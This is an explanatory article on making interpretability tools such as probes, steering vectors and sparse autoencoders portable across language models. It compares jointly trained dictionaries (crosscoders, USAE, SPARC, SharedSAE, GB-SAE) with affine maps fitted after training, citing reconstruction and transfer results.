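# Training one feature dictionary over several models, or mapping finished tools between them: which makes interpretability tools portable

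## Why does an interpretability tool stop working on a different model?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network is doing by examining its internal numbers, not just its outputs. For large language models, it has produced detectors that pick up signs of deception or harmful intent while a model runs, internal directions that steer a model's behaviour, and long catalogues of the concepts a model appears to represent. Bakker and Louizos (2026) note in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that developers already run such detectors as misuse safeguards on models open to the public.

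Nearly all interpretability tools are built for a single model. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which researchers use labelled data to find a direction inside the model they want to explain. This work has to be repeated for each new model. Two lines of research try to avoid that repetition. One trains a single feature dictionary over several models at once. The other leaves the existing tools unchanged and fits a mapping from the old model to the new one.

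### What the tools read

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This list is the residual stream. It starts as the token's input embedding, and each attention and feed-forward block adds its output to the list. An activation is the list for one token after one layer. Its length is the model's width, which is 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

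Most tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation further along that direction contains more of the concept. Researchers call such a concept a feature.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from an activation. A linear probe is a list of weights *w*, one for each entry of the activation *h*. Its score is *w·h*, the sum of each weight times the matching entry. Engineers train a probe on labelled texts, such as honest and deceptive ones. A steering vector is added to the activations during a run to change the model's output. Engineers usually compute it by subtracting the average activation over texts without a concept from the average over texts with it.

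In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They tested three models from different families and held the side effect on unrelated text fixed, so that no direction could do better just by being applied more strongly. A good probe discounts directions along which texts vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference of averages, which ignores that variation.

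Probes and steering vectors each cover one concept that somebody thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the catalogue. Models seem to pack more features into an activation than it has coordinates, which researchers call superposition, so reading the coordinates one by one reveals little. An SAE rewrites the activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned dictionary. In the version that Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, use as their building block:

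$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x-b)+b_{lat})\big)+b$$

The encoder matrix gives every dictionary entry, or latent, a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, TopK keeps the *k* largest, and the decoder sums the directions of the remaining latents, weighted by their scores. The vectors *b* and *b_lat* are learned offsets. The dictionaries hold 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active on any token.

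A latent starts out as a number in a list. It becomes useful once an automated labeller describes it, based on the texts on which it fires most strongly. Labelling is the expensive part, and its results are uneven. When Ognev and colleagues scored such descriptions for ordinary single-model SAEs, between 4% and 10% reached their threshold for a clear label, depending on the model. A new model normally requires a new SAE and new labels.

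### The same concept on a different axis

Suppose a model's activations have just two coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 1 for French text and 0 for English. A probe for harmfulness then has weights *w* = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5. Now suppose a second model has the same knowledge, but with the two coordinates swapped.

| Text | Activation in model A | Probe score | Activation in model B | Probe score |
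|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Harmful, French | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Harmless, English | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless, French | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

On model B the probe detects French instead of harmfulness, so it flags half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. The other tools fail the same way. The vector (1, 0), meant to steer towards harmfulness, makes the model write in French, and a latent labelled "harmful request" fires on recipes written in French. If model B had three coordinates, the probe could not be applied at all, because the dot product of two weights and three numbers is undefined.

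Training scores a model on its predictions and doesn't fix which axes it uses internally, so two training runs can learn similar things but represent them in coordinates that are rotated and mixed across thousands of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the probes performed at chance even though the models have the same width and number of layers. Models also differ in the scale of their activations. In the four models of about one billion parameters that Ognev and colleagues studied, the typical length of an activation varied by three orders of magnitude, so a fixed threshold would be meaningless even if the axes matched.

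An interpretability tool can keep working on a close relative of its original model, but transfer is harder when the new model was trained separately. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes for harmful requests from base models in four families and tested them on two successors, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model. The direction for harmfulness turned by up to 35 degrees, but the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before. A 35-degree turn leaves a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the old direction, which makes this result less surprising.

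### What would count as portable

A tool can still work on a new model in a weaker or a stronger sense, so it helps to distinguish three tests.

- **Detection.** The tool still separates texts with the concept from texts without it.
- **Label.** The written description still fits whatever the tool responds to on the new model.
- **Behaviour.** Adding or removing the tool's direction changes the new model's output as it changed the old one's.

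Results tend to get worse as the tests become more demanding. Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map to transfer probes and steering vectors between their three models. Probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probes. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 pairs, but this is only a tendency, because nine of the pairs were inconclusive by criteria set beforehand. For labels, Ognev and colleagues compared how well one description suited the same latent in different models. Scores for how clearly the description identifies what the latent fires on correlated at about 0.9 across models, while scores for the latent's causal effect on the output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. The same latent can therefore respond to the same texts in two models but affect their outputs differently.

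The order is not strict, though. A direction that steers well may be rather poor at detection, as the gap between the best probe and the best steering vector shows, so each test needs its own measurement.

Detection usually comes as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one: 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a transferred probe the informative figure is the share of above-chance performance that survives,

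$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{transferred}-0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{native}-0.5}$$

where "native" means a probe trained directly on the model in question. In one of Bakker and Louizos's safety tests a monitor brought in from other models scored 0.864, and one of the same design trained on the target scored 0.949, so about 81% survived. AUROC depends only on how examples are ranked and ignores where the alarm threshold sits, which flatters transferred monitors a little. When they fixed the false-alarm rate at 10% and counted how many true cases the monitor caught, the losses from transfer were larger.

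Dictionaries have to meet a more basic requirement first, which is to reproduce the activations they claim to describe. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures this:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, one no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one goes negative. But some of the variance may not matter to the model, so researchers also splice the reconstruction into a running model in place of the real activation and look at cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The cross-entropy recovered is

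$$\frac{CE_{mean}-CE_{spliced}}{CE_{mean}-CE_{clean}}$$

with $CE_{mean}$ the value when the average activation goes in instead. Suppose the untouched model scores 2.4, the spliced one 2.5 and the one running on the average 7.4: the reconstruction recovers 4.9 out of 5.0, or 98%. The two measures can sit some way apart. The single-model SAEs of Ognev and colleagues averaged an FVE of 0.83 and recovered 0.96 of the cross-entropy. Both figures are averages over ordinary tokens, which is a real weakness for safety work, because a dictionary could miss a rare and dangerous behaviour entirely and lose almost nothing on either.

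### Two routes, and starting again

The first route trains a joint dictionary, which is one set of latents over several models at once, with a separate direction for each latent in every model. The original form is the crosscoder. Anything attached to a latent, such as a label, has a counterpart in each model from the start. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used such a dictionary to transfer a steering vector for sycophancy from a Llama model to a Qwen model. They found the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to the vector, then averaged the Qwen directions of those latents, weighted by closeness. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, though this is a single illustrated case.

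The other route keeps the existing tools and fits a map, usually a matrix and an offset, from one model's activation space to another's. In the toy example, the map is the matrix that swaps the two coordinates. Fitting a map requires only both models' activations on ordinary text, with no labels. Mukherjee tested maps of this kind on 110 pairs of models. Bakker and Louizos instead describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts, which gives every model the same coordinates. They train the probe on those coordinates, so they don't need to fit a map.

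Some designs fall between training a shared dictionary and mapping finished tools from one model to another. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) train a common space over several models without a sparse dictionary and connect each model to it through its own adapters.

Instead of transferring a tool, a team with a new model can run the old labelled texts through it and train a native tool. That native tool is the baseline for a transferred one, which sometimes does much worse. Bakker and Louizos took a probe that predicts whether a mathematical solution will be correct and moved it to GPT-OSS-20B, where it scored an AUROC of about 0.53, close to chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79, so the model did contain information that the transferred probe missed. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports something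 similar for probes moved between two small Pythia models. They worked on most datasets but failed on code and language identification, and retraining them on the larger model closed the gap.

### Why models might share features at all

Both routes require separately trained models to have something in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument that they do in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that neural networks, even ones trained on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence was that stronger language models arrange captions more like the way vision models arrange the matching pictures.

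How far models' representations converge is in dispute. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more data. The test finds an item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's space and counts the overlap. Between a text model and an image model, the overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 items to choose from and 0.8% with 15 million, so the two shared only coarse structure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the similarity measures for network size. According to Koepke and colleagues, this removed most of the evidence for global convergence, but local neighbourhoods remained similar. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) responds that the trend towards convergence holds for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but agrees that text and image models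 align much less than pairs of the same kind.

The relevant pairs for moving tools between language models are those of the same kind, and the evidence for them is much better. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ordered similarities within a category almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But similar geometry does not guarantee a usable map. Before training their common space, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model to Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often it picked out the matching text among 4,096. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and only the high scorers went into the main study. Some pairs of language models seem not to align through a linear map, and we can learn little about them from success rates measured on pre-screened models.

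### Giving two models the same text

Both routes learn from the activations of several models on the same text, but the models split that text differently because each has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One model treats "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". The tenth token in one model may be the eleventh in the other, so pairing activations by position would soon pair unrelated words.

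Jiralerspong and Bricken solved this for two models, and Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to any number. It walks through all the token sequences in parallel:

1. Take the next token in each model and turn it back into text. If the strings agree, pair those tokens and move on.
2. If they disagree, add one more token to whichever model's string is currently shortest, and compare again.
3. When all the strings agree, close the window and keep each model's activation at the last token in it.

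Suppose the first model reads "1989" as one token and the second splits it into "198" and "9". After one token each, the second model's string is shorter, so the procedure adds its next token, "9". The strings now match, and the procedure pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9". The last token is the right one to use because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation earlier in the string can't reflect all of it.

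In practice, tokenizer disagreements are small. Across 4 million windows and four tokenizers, 93% of windows closed after one token from each model. Only nine of 11,505 chunks of English web text had a window that reached the 16-token cap. Seven of those contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, which some tokenizers split in the middle of a character, and the other two contained very long digit strings. Because the corpus was English, we can infer little from the failure rate about a dictionary for Khmer.

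Kim and colleagues use a simpler method. They choose stretches of text that start at the beginning of a passage and end at a token boundary in every source model, then take the activation at the final token. When they later added a model with another tokenizer, at least 99.83% of the chosen endpoints were also token boundaries for that model. A closed window also ends on a boundary common to all the tokenizers, so the two methods should pick out much the same positions. Both give one activation per model at each position.

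## How is one dictionary trained over several models?

A crosscoder learns a joint dictionary from the matched activations of several models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, designed it for the layers of a single model, where a feature often persists from one layer to the next and separate SAEs would list it again at each layer. The method can also take activations from different models, and the second half of their note uses it to compare them. They ask readers to treat the note, a preliminary research update, like results presented at a lab meeting.

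### The crosscoder

A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each model, but the models share one code, the list of latent values at a given position. For two models A and B with activations $a^A$ and $a^B$, the crosscoder works as follows.

1. Each encoder matrix turns its own model's activation into one score per latent. The matrices can have different shapes, so the models can have different widths.
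2. The crosscoder adds the two sets of scores and an offset, then sets negative totals to zero:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^A_{enc}a^A+W^B_{enc}a^B+b_{enc}\big)$$

3. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's activation from this one code:

$$\hat a^m=W^m_{dec}f+b^m_{dec},\qquad m\in\{A,B\}$$

4. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_m\lVert a^m-\hat a^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d^A_i\rVert+\lVert d^B_i\rVert\big)$$

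Here $d^m_i$ is the decoder direction of latent *i* in model *m*. The first part sums the reconstruction error over the models. The second is a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ that pushes most latent values to zero.

Suppose that, for one latent at one position, model A's encoder contributes a score of 3, model B's contributes 2, and the offset is −4. The latent's value is then 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. If its decoder direction has length 1.5 in model A and 0.5 in model B, the latent adds 1 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 2 to the penalty, before the penalty is multiplied by $\lambda$.

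The penalty has to include the decoder lengths. Otherwise, the crosscoder could halve every latent value, double the length of every decoder direction and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty. Adding the lengths also matters for telling shared latents from exclusive ones. Lindsey and colleagues considered taking the square root of the sum of squares instead. A latent with length 1 in both models would then add 1.41 to the penalty per unit of activation, while two separate latents, each with length 1 in one model, would add 2, so the penalty would favour merging them. With plain addition, both arrangements add 2, so the penalty itself doesn't favour either. They used addition in all their experiments and recommend the other version only where model-specific latents don't matter.

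The models' activations also need a common scale. If one model's activations are a thousand times longer than the other's, its errors dominate the first part of the loss, and the dictionary mostly learns to reconstruct that model's activations. In experiments across layers, Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately before training.

A latent counts as the same latent in both models because it is active on the same text. Each model's decoder learns its own direction for it, and the loss does not require the two directions to be similar. The method can therefore be used on models whose axes are unrelated.

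### Telling shared latents from exclusive ones

After training, the decoder lengths give a simple reading of where a latent matters. The penalty charges for length, so a direction that doesn't help to reconstruct a model shrinks towards zero in that model. The relative decoder norm of latent *i* in model B is

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert d^B_i\rVert}{\lVert d^A_i\rVert+\lVert d^B_i\rVert}$$

For the latent above, with lengths 1.5 and 0.5, this ratio is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. The latent helps to reconstruct both models' activations but contributes more to model A's. A value near 0.5 suggests a shared latent, and values near 0 or 1 suggest an exclusive one. Researchers have to choose the cut-offs between them. When Lindsey and colleagues compared activations before and after a feed-forward block, they treated latents between 0.3 and 0.7 as present on both sides and called that range arbitrary.

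Their main demonstration used a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative norms fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model and the rest shared. As expected, the two decoder directions were closely aligned in almost all of the shared latents. In a few thousand, the directions were uncorrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had put an existing concept to a new use in these cases, but they didn't investigate. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that such latents tend to be active on many tokens and to mix unrelated meanings.

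The same method works with more models and more layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, so they didn't have to decide in advance which layers correspond. The early layers of all three models tended to share latents, and so did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the two larger ones. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders on snapshots of a single model taken during pre-training to follow features as they emerge.

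### The missing model

All of these are comparisons, so all the models are available. A crosscoder is awkward to use for monitoring a deployed model because it computes its code from all its models together, and only the deployed one is available.

In the worked example, suppose only model B is running. Its encoder contributes 2 and model A contributes nothing, so the latent's value is ReLU(2 − 4), which is 0. The latent is therefore inactive on a text where it should be active. With only model A running, the value is ReLU(3 − 4), which is also 0. Substituting the missing model's average contribution would prevent the largest errors, but that average is the same for every text. To get the correct value, an engineer would have to run the old model alongside the new one on every text and match up their tokens for as long as the monitor was in use.

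A second limitation is that both models share each latent's value. If a feature is strongly active in one model and weakly active in the other on a particular token, the crosscoder cannot record the difference. The decoder lengths can only capture the typical ratio between the feature's strengths in the two models.

Lindsey and colleagues also tried encoders that read from fewer layers. In one variant, each latent read from a single layer, and its decoder reconstructed that layer and all the later ones. This variant needed a dictionary roughly three to four times as large to do as well as the full crosscoder, but it showed that a code computed from one source can reconstruct several. The later designs apply this idea across models.

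### Encoding with one model at a time

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, built a joint dictionary for vision models at about the same time as the crosscoder. Their design, abbreviated USAE, also gives every model its own encoder and decoder, but it never adds the encoders' scores together. Each training step picks one model *i* at random, computes the code from that model alone, and asks every decoder to rebuild its own model's activation from it:

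$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^i_{enc}(a^i-b^i)\big),\qquad \hat a^j=W^j_{dec}\,z,\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_j\lVert a^j-\hat a^j\rVert$$

The step then updates only the encoder and decoder of the chosen model. Thasarathan and colleagues chose this scheme partly for computational reasons. Encoding and decoding with all models at every step takes too much memory, and picking one random model to encode and another to decode made training converge slowly.

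This removes the problem of the missing model, because each encoder is trained to work alone from the first step. But it puts no direct pressure on the encoders to agree. Suppose one encoder uses latent 12 for pictures of buses and another uses latent 700. Every decoder can learn a "bus" direction for both latents without increasing the reconstruction error, although the duplication wastes room in the dictionary. A label written for latent 12 would then be useless on the second model.

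In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) measured how often latents in a shared dictionary are active for only some of the models. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents over three sets of activations: one from DINO, an image model, and one each from the separate image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. In the USAE dictionary, only 45.3% of latents were ever active in all three sets, while 33.6% were active in two and 17.7% in just one. 39% of the latents were never active for the text encoder, compared with 9% for DINO.

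### Selecting the same latents for every model

SPARC, the design of Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, addresses this by forcing all models to use the same latents at each position. Each encoder scores every latent. SPARC adds the scores across models, finds the *k* latents with the highest totals, and keeps those latents in every model's code:

$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_k\Big(\sum_m h^m\Big),\qquad z^m_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(h^m_i)\ \text{for}\ i\in I,\ \text{and}\ 0\ \text{otherwise}$$

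Here $h^m$ is the list of scores from model *m*. This is joint selection, in which the scores from all the models together determine which latents are active. In solo selection, only one model's scores determine this. Unlike a crosscoder, SPARC keeps a separate code for each model, so a latent can be strongly active in one model and weakly active in another.

SPARC also adds a cross-reconstruction error to the loss for rebuilding each model's activation from its own code. It decodes model A's code with model B's decoder and compares the result with model B's activation. This is meant to ensure that a latent carries the same information in each model, not just that it activates in all of them at the same time.

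The selection rule was essential. With cross-reconstruction but separate selection for each model, 48.8% of latents were active in only two of the three sets of activations. With joint selection, 84.4% were active in all three and the rest in none. Concept agreement between models, where 1 means perfect overlap, was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for USAE. Part of this gain is automatic, because joint selection picks the same latents for every model.

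A small example with three latents and room for only one shows what joint selection does and where it can go wrong.

| Scores used | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 5 | 4 | 0 | Latent 1 |
| Model B alone | 0 | 4 | 5 | Latent 3 |
| Sum of both | 5 | 8 | 5 | Latent 2 |
| Sum, if B's scores were 100 times larger | 5 | 404 | 500 | Latent 3 |
| Sum, after scaling each model's scores to length 1 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.78 | Latent 2 |

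Joint selection picks latent 2, which scores fairly high in both models, so the decoders learn during training to rebuild this text from latent 2. When model A runs by itself, it selects latent 1, which no decoder has learned to use for this text. SPARC's joint selection makes the models agree, but it brings back the crosscoder's problem because the selection needs all the models.

The fourth row shows a separate problem, in which a model with much larger scores dominates the selection and the other models are left with the features that suit it. According to Ognev and colleagues, SPARC limits this by first scaling every activation to the same length. When they ran it on four language models, each supplied between 21% and 28% of the total score. But the scaling removes the activation's original length from the code, so the dictionary can recover only its direction.

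### Training for joint and solo use

SharedSAE, the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues built for language models, keeps SPARC's general layout and changes how it selects latents. Each model's encoder produces a list of non-negative scores $a_m$. In half of the training steps, the method scales each list to length 1 before adding them, as in the last row of the example. In the other half, it picks one model *u* at random and uses that model's scores alone:

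$$I=\begin{cases}\mathrm{TopK}_k\Big(\sum_m \dfrac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\Big) & \text{with probability } 0.5\\[2mm] \mathrm{TopK}_k(a_u),\ u\ \text{random} & \text{with probability } 0.5\end{cases}$$

Either way, all models use the selected latents in that step. The scaling affects only which latents are selected. Each model's code still contains its original scores, so it preserves the size of that model's activations.

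The original scores create a new problem for cross-reconstruction, because a code from a model with small activations is far too weak to reconstruct another model's large activations. SharedSAE therefore multiplies the code by the ratio of the two models' score lengths before decoding it into the other model. Computing that ratio requires the target model's scores, which aren't available when only the source model is running. A learned constant for each model can replace the ratio, with some loss of accuracy. A monitor doesn't need this correction, because it reads a model through that model's own encoder and decoder.

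Ognev and colleagues removed these parts one at a time to test them, using a smaller preliminary set-up with 800,000 positions and 256 active latents per token. In the table, "share" is a model's FVE divided by the FVE of its own single-model SAE, averaged over four models.

| Part removed | Measure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling the scores before adding | Largest contribution of any one model to the selection | about 25% | 93% |
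| Solo selection during training | FVE of Gemma when it selects alone | 0.727 | 0.155 |
| Matching the sizes of codes between models | Share | 0.945 | −3.03 |
| Cross-reconstruction | FVE when one model's code rebuilds another | 0.602 | 0.042 |

The second row is the most relevant to portability. When training included no solo selection, the dictionary was nearly useless for Gemma alone. Using solo selection in a quarter of the training steps was enough to fix this, raising the figure to 0.713.

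The last row shows that removing cross-reconstruction destroyed the ability to carry a code from one model to another but barely changed the share, which was 0.943 without it and 0.945 with it. A joint dictionary can therefore reconstruct every model very well while its latents mean something different in each, so reconstruction alone is not enough to judge one.

The relative decoder norm is also useless for SharedSAE, because training rescales every decoder direction to length 1 at each step, which makes the ratio 0.5 for every latent. Ognev and colleagues compare code values instead. For each model, they compute the share of the total code value that falls on a given latent, then divide one model's share by the sum of both models' shares. If a latent accounts for 0.03% of the total in one model and 0.01% in the other, the result for the first is 0.75.

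The models in the four-model SharedSAE share the numbering of the latents, and training is meant to make latent 8,319, for example, respond to the same thing in each model. They don't share one set of directions, so the word "dictionary" can mislead. The SharedSAE has 478 million trainable parameters, as many as four separate SAEs of the same size.

### One direction for every model

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) argue that USAE and SPARC leave concepts in each model's own space and align only their index numbers. Their alternative, GB-SAE, gives each shared latent a single decoder direction that all models use.

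To make that possible, GB-SAE first multiplies each model's activations by a fixed random matrix that gives them all the same number of coordinates, 768 in their experiments. The random matrix roughly preserves distances within a model but does nothing to align one model with another. That task falls to the encoder, which is the same for every model:

$$z_i=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}a'_i+b_{enc})\big)$$

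where $a'_i$ is the converted activation of model *i*. A learned gate *g*, with one number between 0 and 1 for each latent, then splits the code into two parts. The shared part goes to a decoder $D^{sh}$ that serves all models, and the rest goes to a private decoder $D^{pr}_i$ for the model in question:

$$\hat a'_i=(g\odot z_i)\,D^{sh}+\big((1-g)\odot z_i\big)\,D^{pr}_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The loss has four terms:

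- the error of the full reconstruction;
- the error of the shared part alone, so that the private decoders can't take over;
- a penalty when two models' shared codes differ on the same input;
- a penalty on gate values near 0.5, which pushes each latent to be either shared or private.

The encoder reads one model at a time, so it normally selects features using that model alone, without needing to run the others. The private decoders also reserve space for features found in only one model, which the other designs don't do.

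Zhu and Luo tested GB-SAE with 6,144 latents on three image models. They measured R², which has the same formula as FVE, though results on image models aren't comparable with results on text. GB-SAE scored 0.60 in total and 0.54 with the shared part alone. A single-model SAE scored 0.71, USAE 0.61 and SPARC 0.55, so using a common set of directions lowered R² little compared with the older joint designs.

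Zhu and Luo's stronger claim is less well supported. They compare the shared part's score of 0.54 with the older methods' cross-reconstruction scores, 0.20 for USAE and 0.41 for SPARC. But the older methods had to rebuild one model's representations from another model's code, while GB-SAE rebuilt each model's representations from its own code, which is much easier. Their retrieval experiment is a better test of alignment. It uses one model's representation of an image to find the same image among another model's representations. With four models and 5,000 images, the shared part ranked the right image first 3% of the time. This is far above chance, but it suggests that the models' shared codes still differ a good deal.

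The results are also sensitive to how the terms are weighted. More weight on the shared reconstruction weakened retrieval, more weight on agreement weakened reconstruction, and pushing too hard on the gates closed them and ruined the alignment. Zhu and Luo offer no rule for choosing the weights beyond trial and error, and they leave language models as an open question. The random conversion may be an obstacle there, because reducing the 4,096 coordinates of a model like Llama-3.1-8B to 768 discards information, and a steering vector found in the smaller space would have no unique counterpart in the model.

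### Reconstruction on four language models

USAE and SPARC were developed for images, so their published results give little idea of how well they work on text. Ognev and colleagues compared them with SharedSAE and a crosscoder on four base models with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents and was trained on 3.9 million matched positions in English educational web text. The activations came from a layer about 85% of the way through each model. The table gives averages on text held out from training. The column without Gemma averages the published figures for the other three models.

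| Method | Mean FVE | Mean FVE without Gemma | Cross-entropy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model SAEs | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, solo selection | 0.803 | 0.798 | 0.957 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.751 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, solo selection | 0.613 | 0.734 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.687 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE kept 96.6% of the FVE of the single-model SAEs. It scored slightly higher when latents were selected for each model separately than when they were selected jointly (0.799). SPARC's score fell from 0.732 with joint selection to 0.613 with separate selection, as the three-latent example suggests it would.

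Much of the gap between the methods comes from Gemma. Under solo selection, SPARC's FVE on Gemma was 0.251 and the crosscoder's was 0.233, while both did tolerably on the other three models. Leaving Gemma out doesn't change the ranking, but it reduces SharedSAE's lead over SPARC from 0.19 to about 0.06, while its lead over USAE hardly changes. USAE is therefore the more serious rival to SharedSAE, and it has the simplest training procedure of the three designs that can run on one model.

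SPARC discards the length of each activation, so Ognev and colleagues supplied the true length at every position before computing FVE, which raises the SPARC figures. A deployed tool would have only one typical length per model, and with that, SPARC's solo figure falls to 0.490.

Ognev and colleagues ran all of these methods themselves, including their competitors'. For SPARC they used the original code and changed little beyond the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the batch size. They rewrote USAE from its published description, using their own method's optimiser settings where the publication gave none. One appendix gives the lack of released code as the reason for the rewrite, which is inconsistent with another that describes checking the result against a released implementation. The crosscoder is also their own version, and the appendix on baselines does not describe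 how they implemented it.

The competitors did get plenty of training. USAE's mean FVE was 0.604 after 8 passes through the data, 0.725 after 32 and 0.760 after 64, by which point it had levelled off. A comparison after 8 passes would have made SharedSAE look far better than it is. Variation between runs is also too small to explain the ranking, since three SharedSAE runs with different random seeds agreed to within 0.003 on each model.

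The choice of models is a bigger concern, because scaling the scores before adding them is designed for models whose activation lengths differ as widely as they do in these four. On models with similar activation lengths, SharedSAE's advantage over SPARC and the crosscoder might be much smaller. The layer matters too. In the preliminary set-up, at about half depth, SharedSAE under solo selection reached 92% to 96% of the single-model FVE, depending on the model.

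Zhu and Luo ran USAE and SPARC on images for their own purposes, which provides a partial independent check. They too found USAE better at rebuilding a model from its own code. SPARC was well ahead at carrying a code from one model to another, scoring 0.41 to USAE's 0.20. In the language-model test, SPARC led by only 0.663 to 0.640, and its score fell to 0.569 without the true lengths, so its advantage may not carry over to text.

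Average cross-entropy also does not reflect some of the damage to individual predictions. Ognev and colleagues used KL divergence, which is 0 for no change, to measure how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens shifted when a reconstruction replaced the real activation. The mean shift was 0.274 for single-model SAEs, 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.515 for USAE. For Qwen3, the shift was about two-thirds larger with SharedSAE (0.309) than with its own SAE (0.186), although the cross-entropy recovered differed by less than two percentage points.

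## How are finished tools carried over by a map fitted afterwards?

A team that already has finished tools for one model can avoid training a joint dictionary by fitting a map between the two models' activations afterwards. Such a post-hoc map is usually affine, meaning a matrix plus an offset:

$$h_B\approx M h_A+m,\qquad h_A\approx R h_B+r$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations of models A and B for the same text. *M* and *m* make up the forward map from A to B, and *R* and *r* the reverse map. Moving existing tools from A to B requires the forward map for steering vectors, the reverse map for probes, and both maps for an SAE.

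### Fitting the map

Fitting an affine map is ordinary linear regression. An engineer runs both models over the same unlabelled text, saves the activations at one layer of each, and finds the *M* and *m* that minimize the squared error $\sum\lVert h_B-Mh_A-m\rVert^2$. Swapping the models and repeating the regression gives *R* and *r*.

Each coordinate of model B needs one weight for every coordinate of model A, which makes 4,096 weights when model A is Llama-3.1-8B. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 short texts, with one activation from each, so they had about three examples per weight. Plain regression would partly fit noise at that ratio, so they added a ridge penalty, $\alpha\lVert M\rVert_F^2$, which is $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared entries of *M*. They chose $\alpha$ by checking the fit on another 3,200 texts.

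A single coordinate shows what the penalty does. If *x* is the input and *y* the output, both measured from their averages, the fitted slope is

$$\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+\alpha}$$

Suppose the true slope is 2 and $\alpha$ is 100. The fitted slope is 1.98 if $\sum x^2$ is 10,000, but only 1 if $\sum x^2$ is 100. The penalty barely shrinks directions along which model A varies a lot and shrinks the rest more. This suppresses noise, but it may also shrink a direction that a tool relies on, because a concept that rarely comes up in the fitting text varies little there. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance on unseen neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment that they used to test their tools. The ridge penalty may not be the main reason for this gap, since any map fits best on the kind of text it was fitted on.

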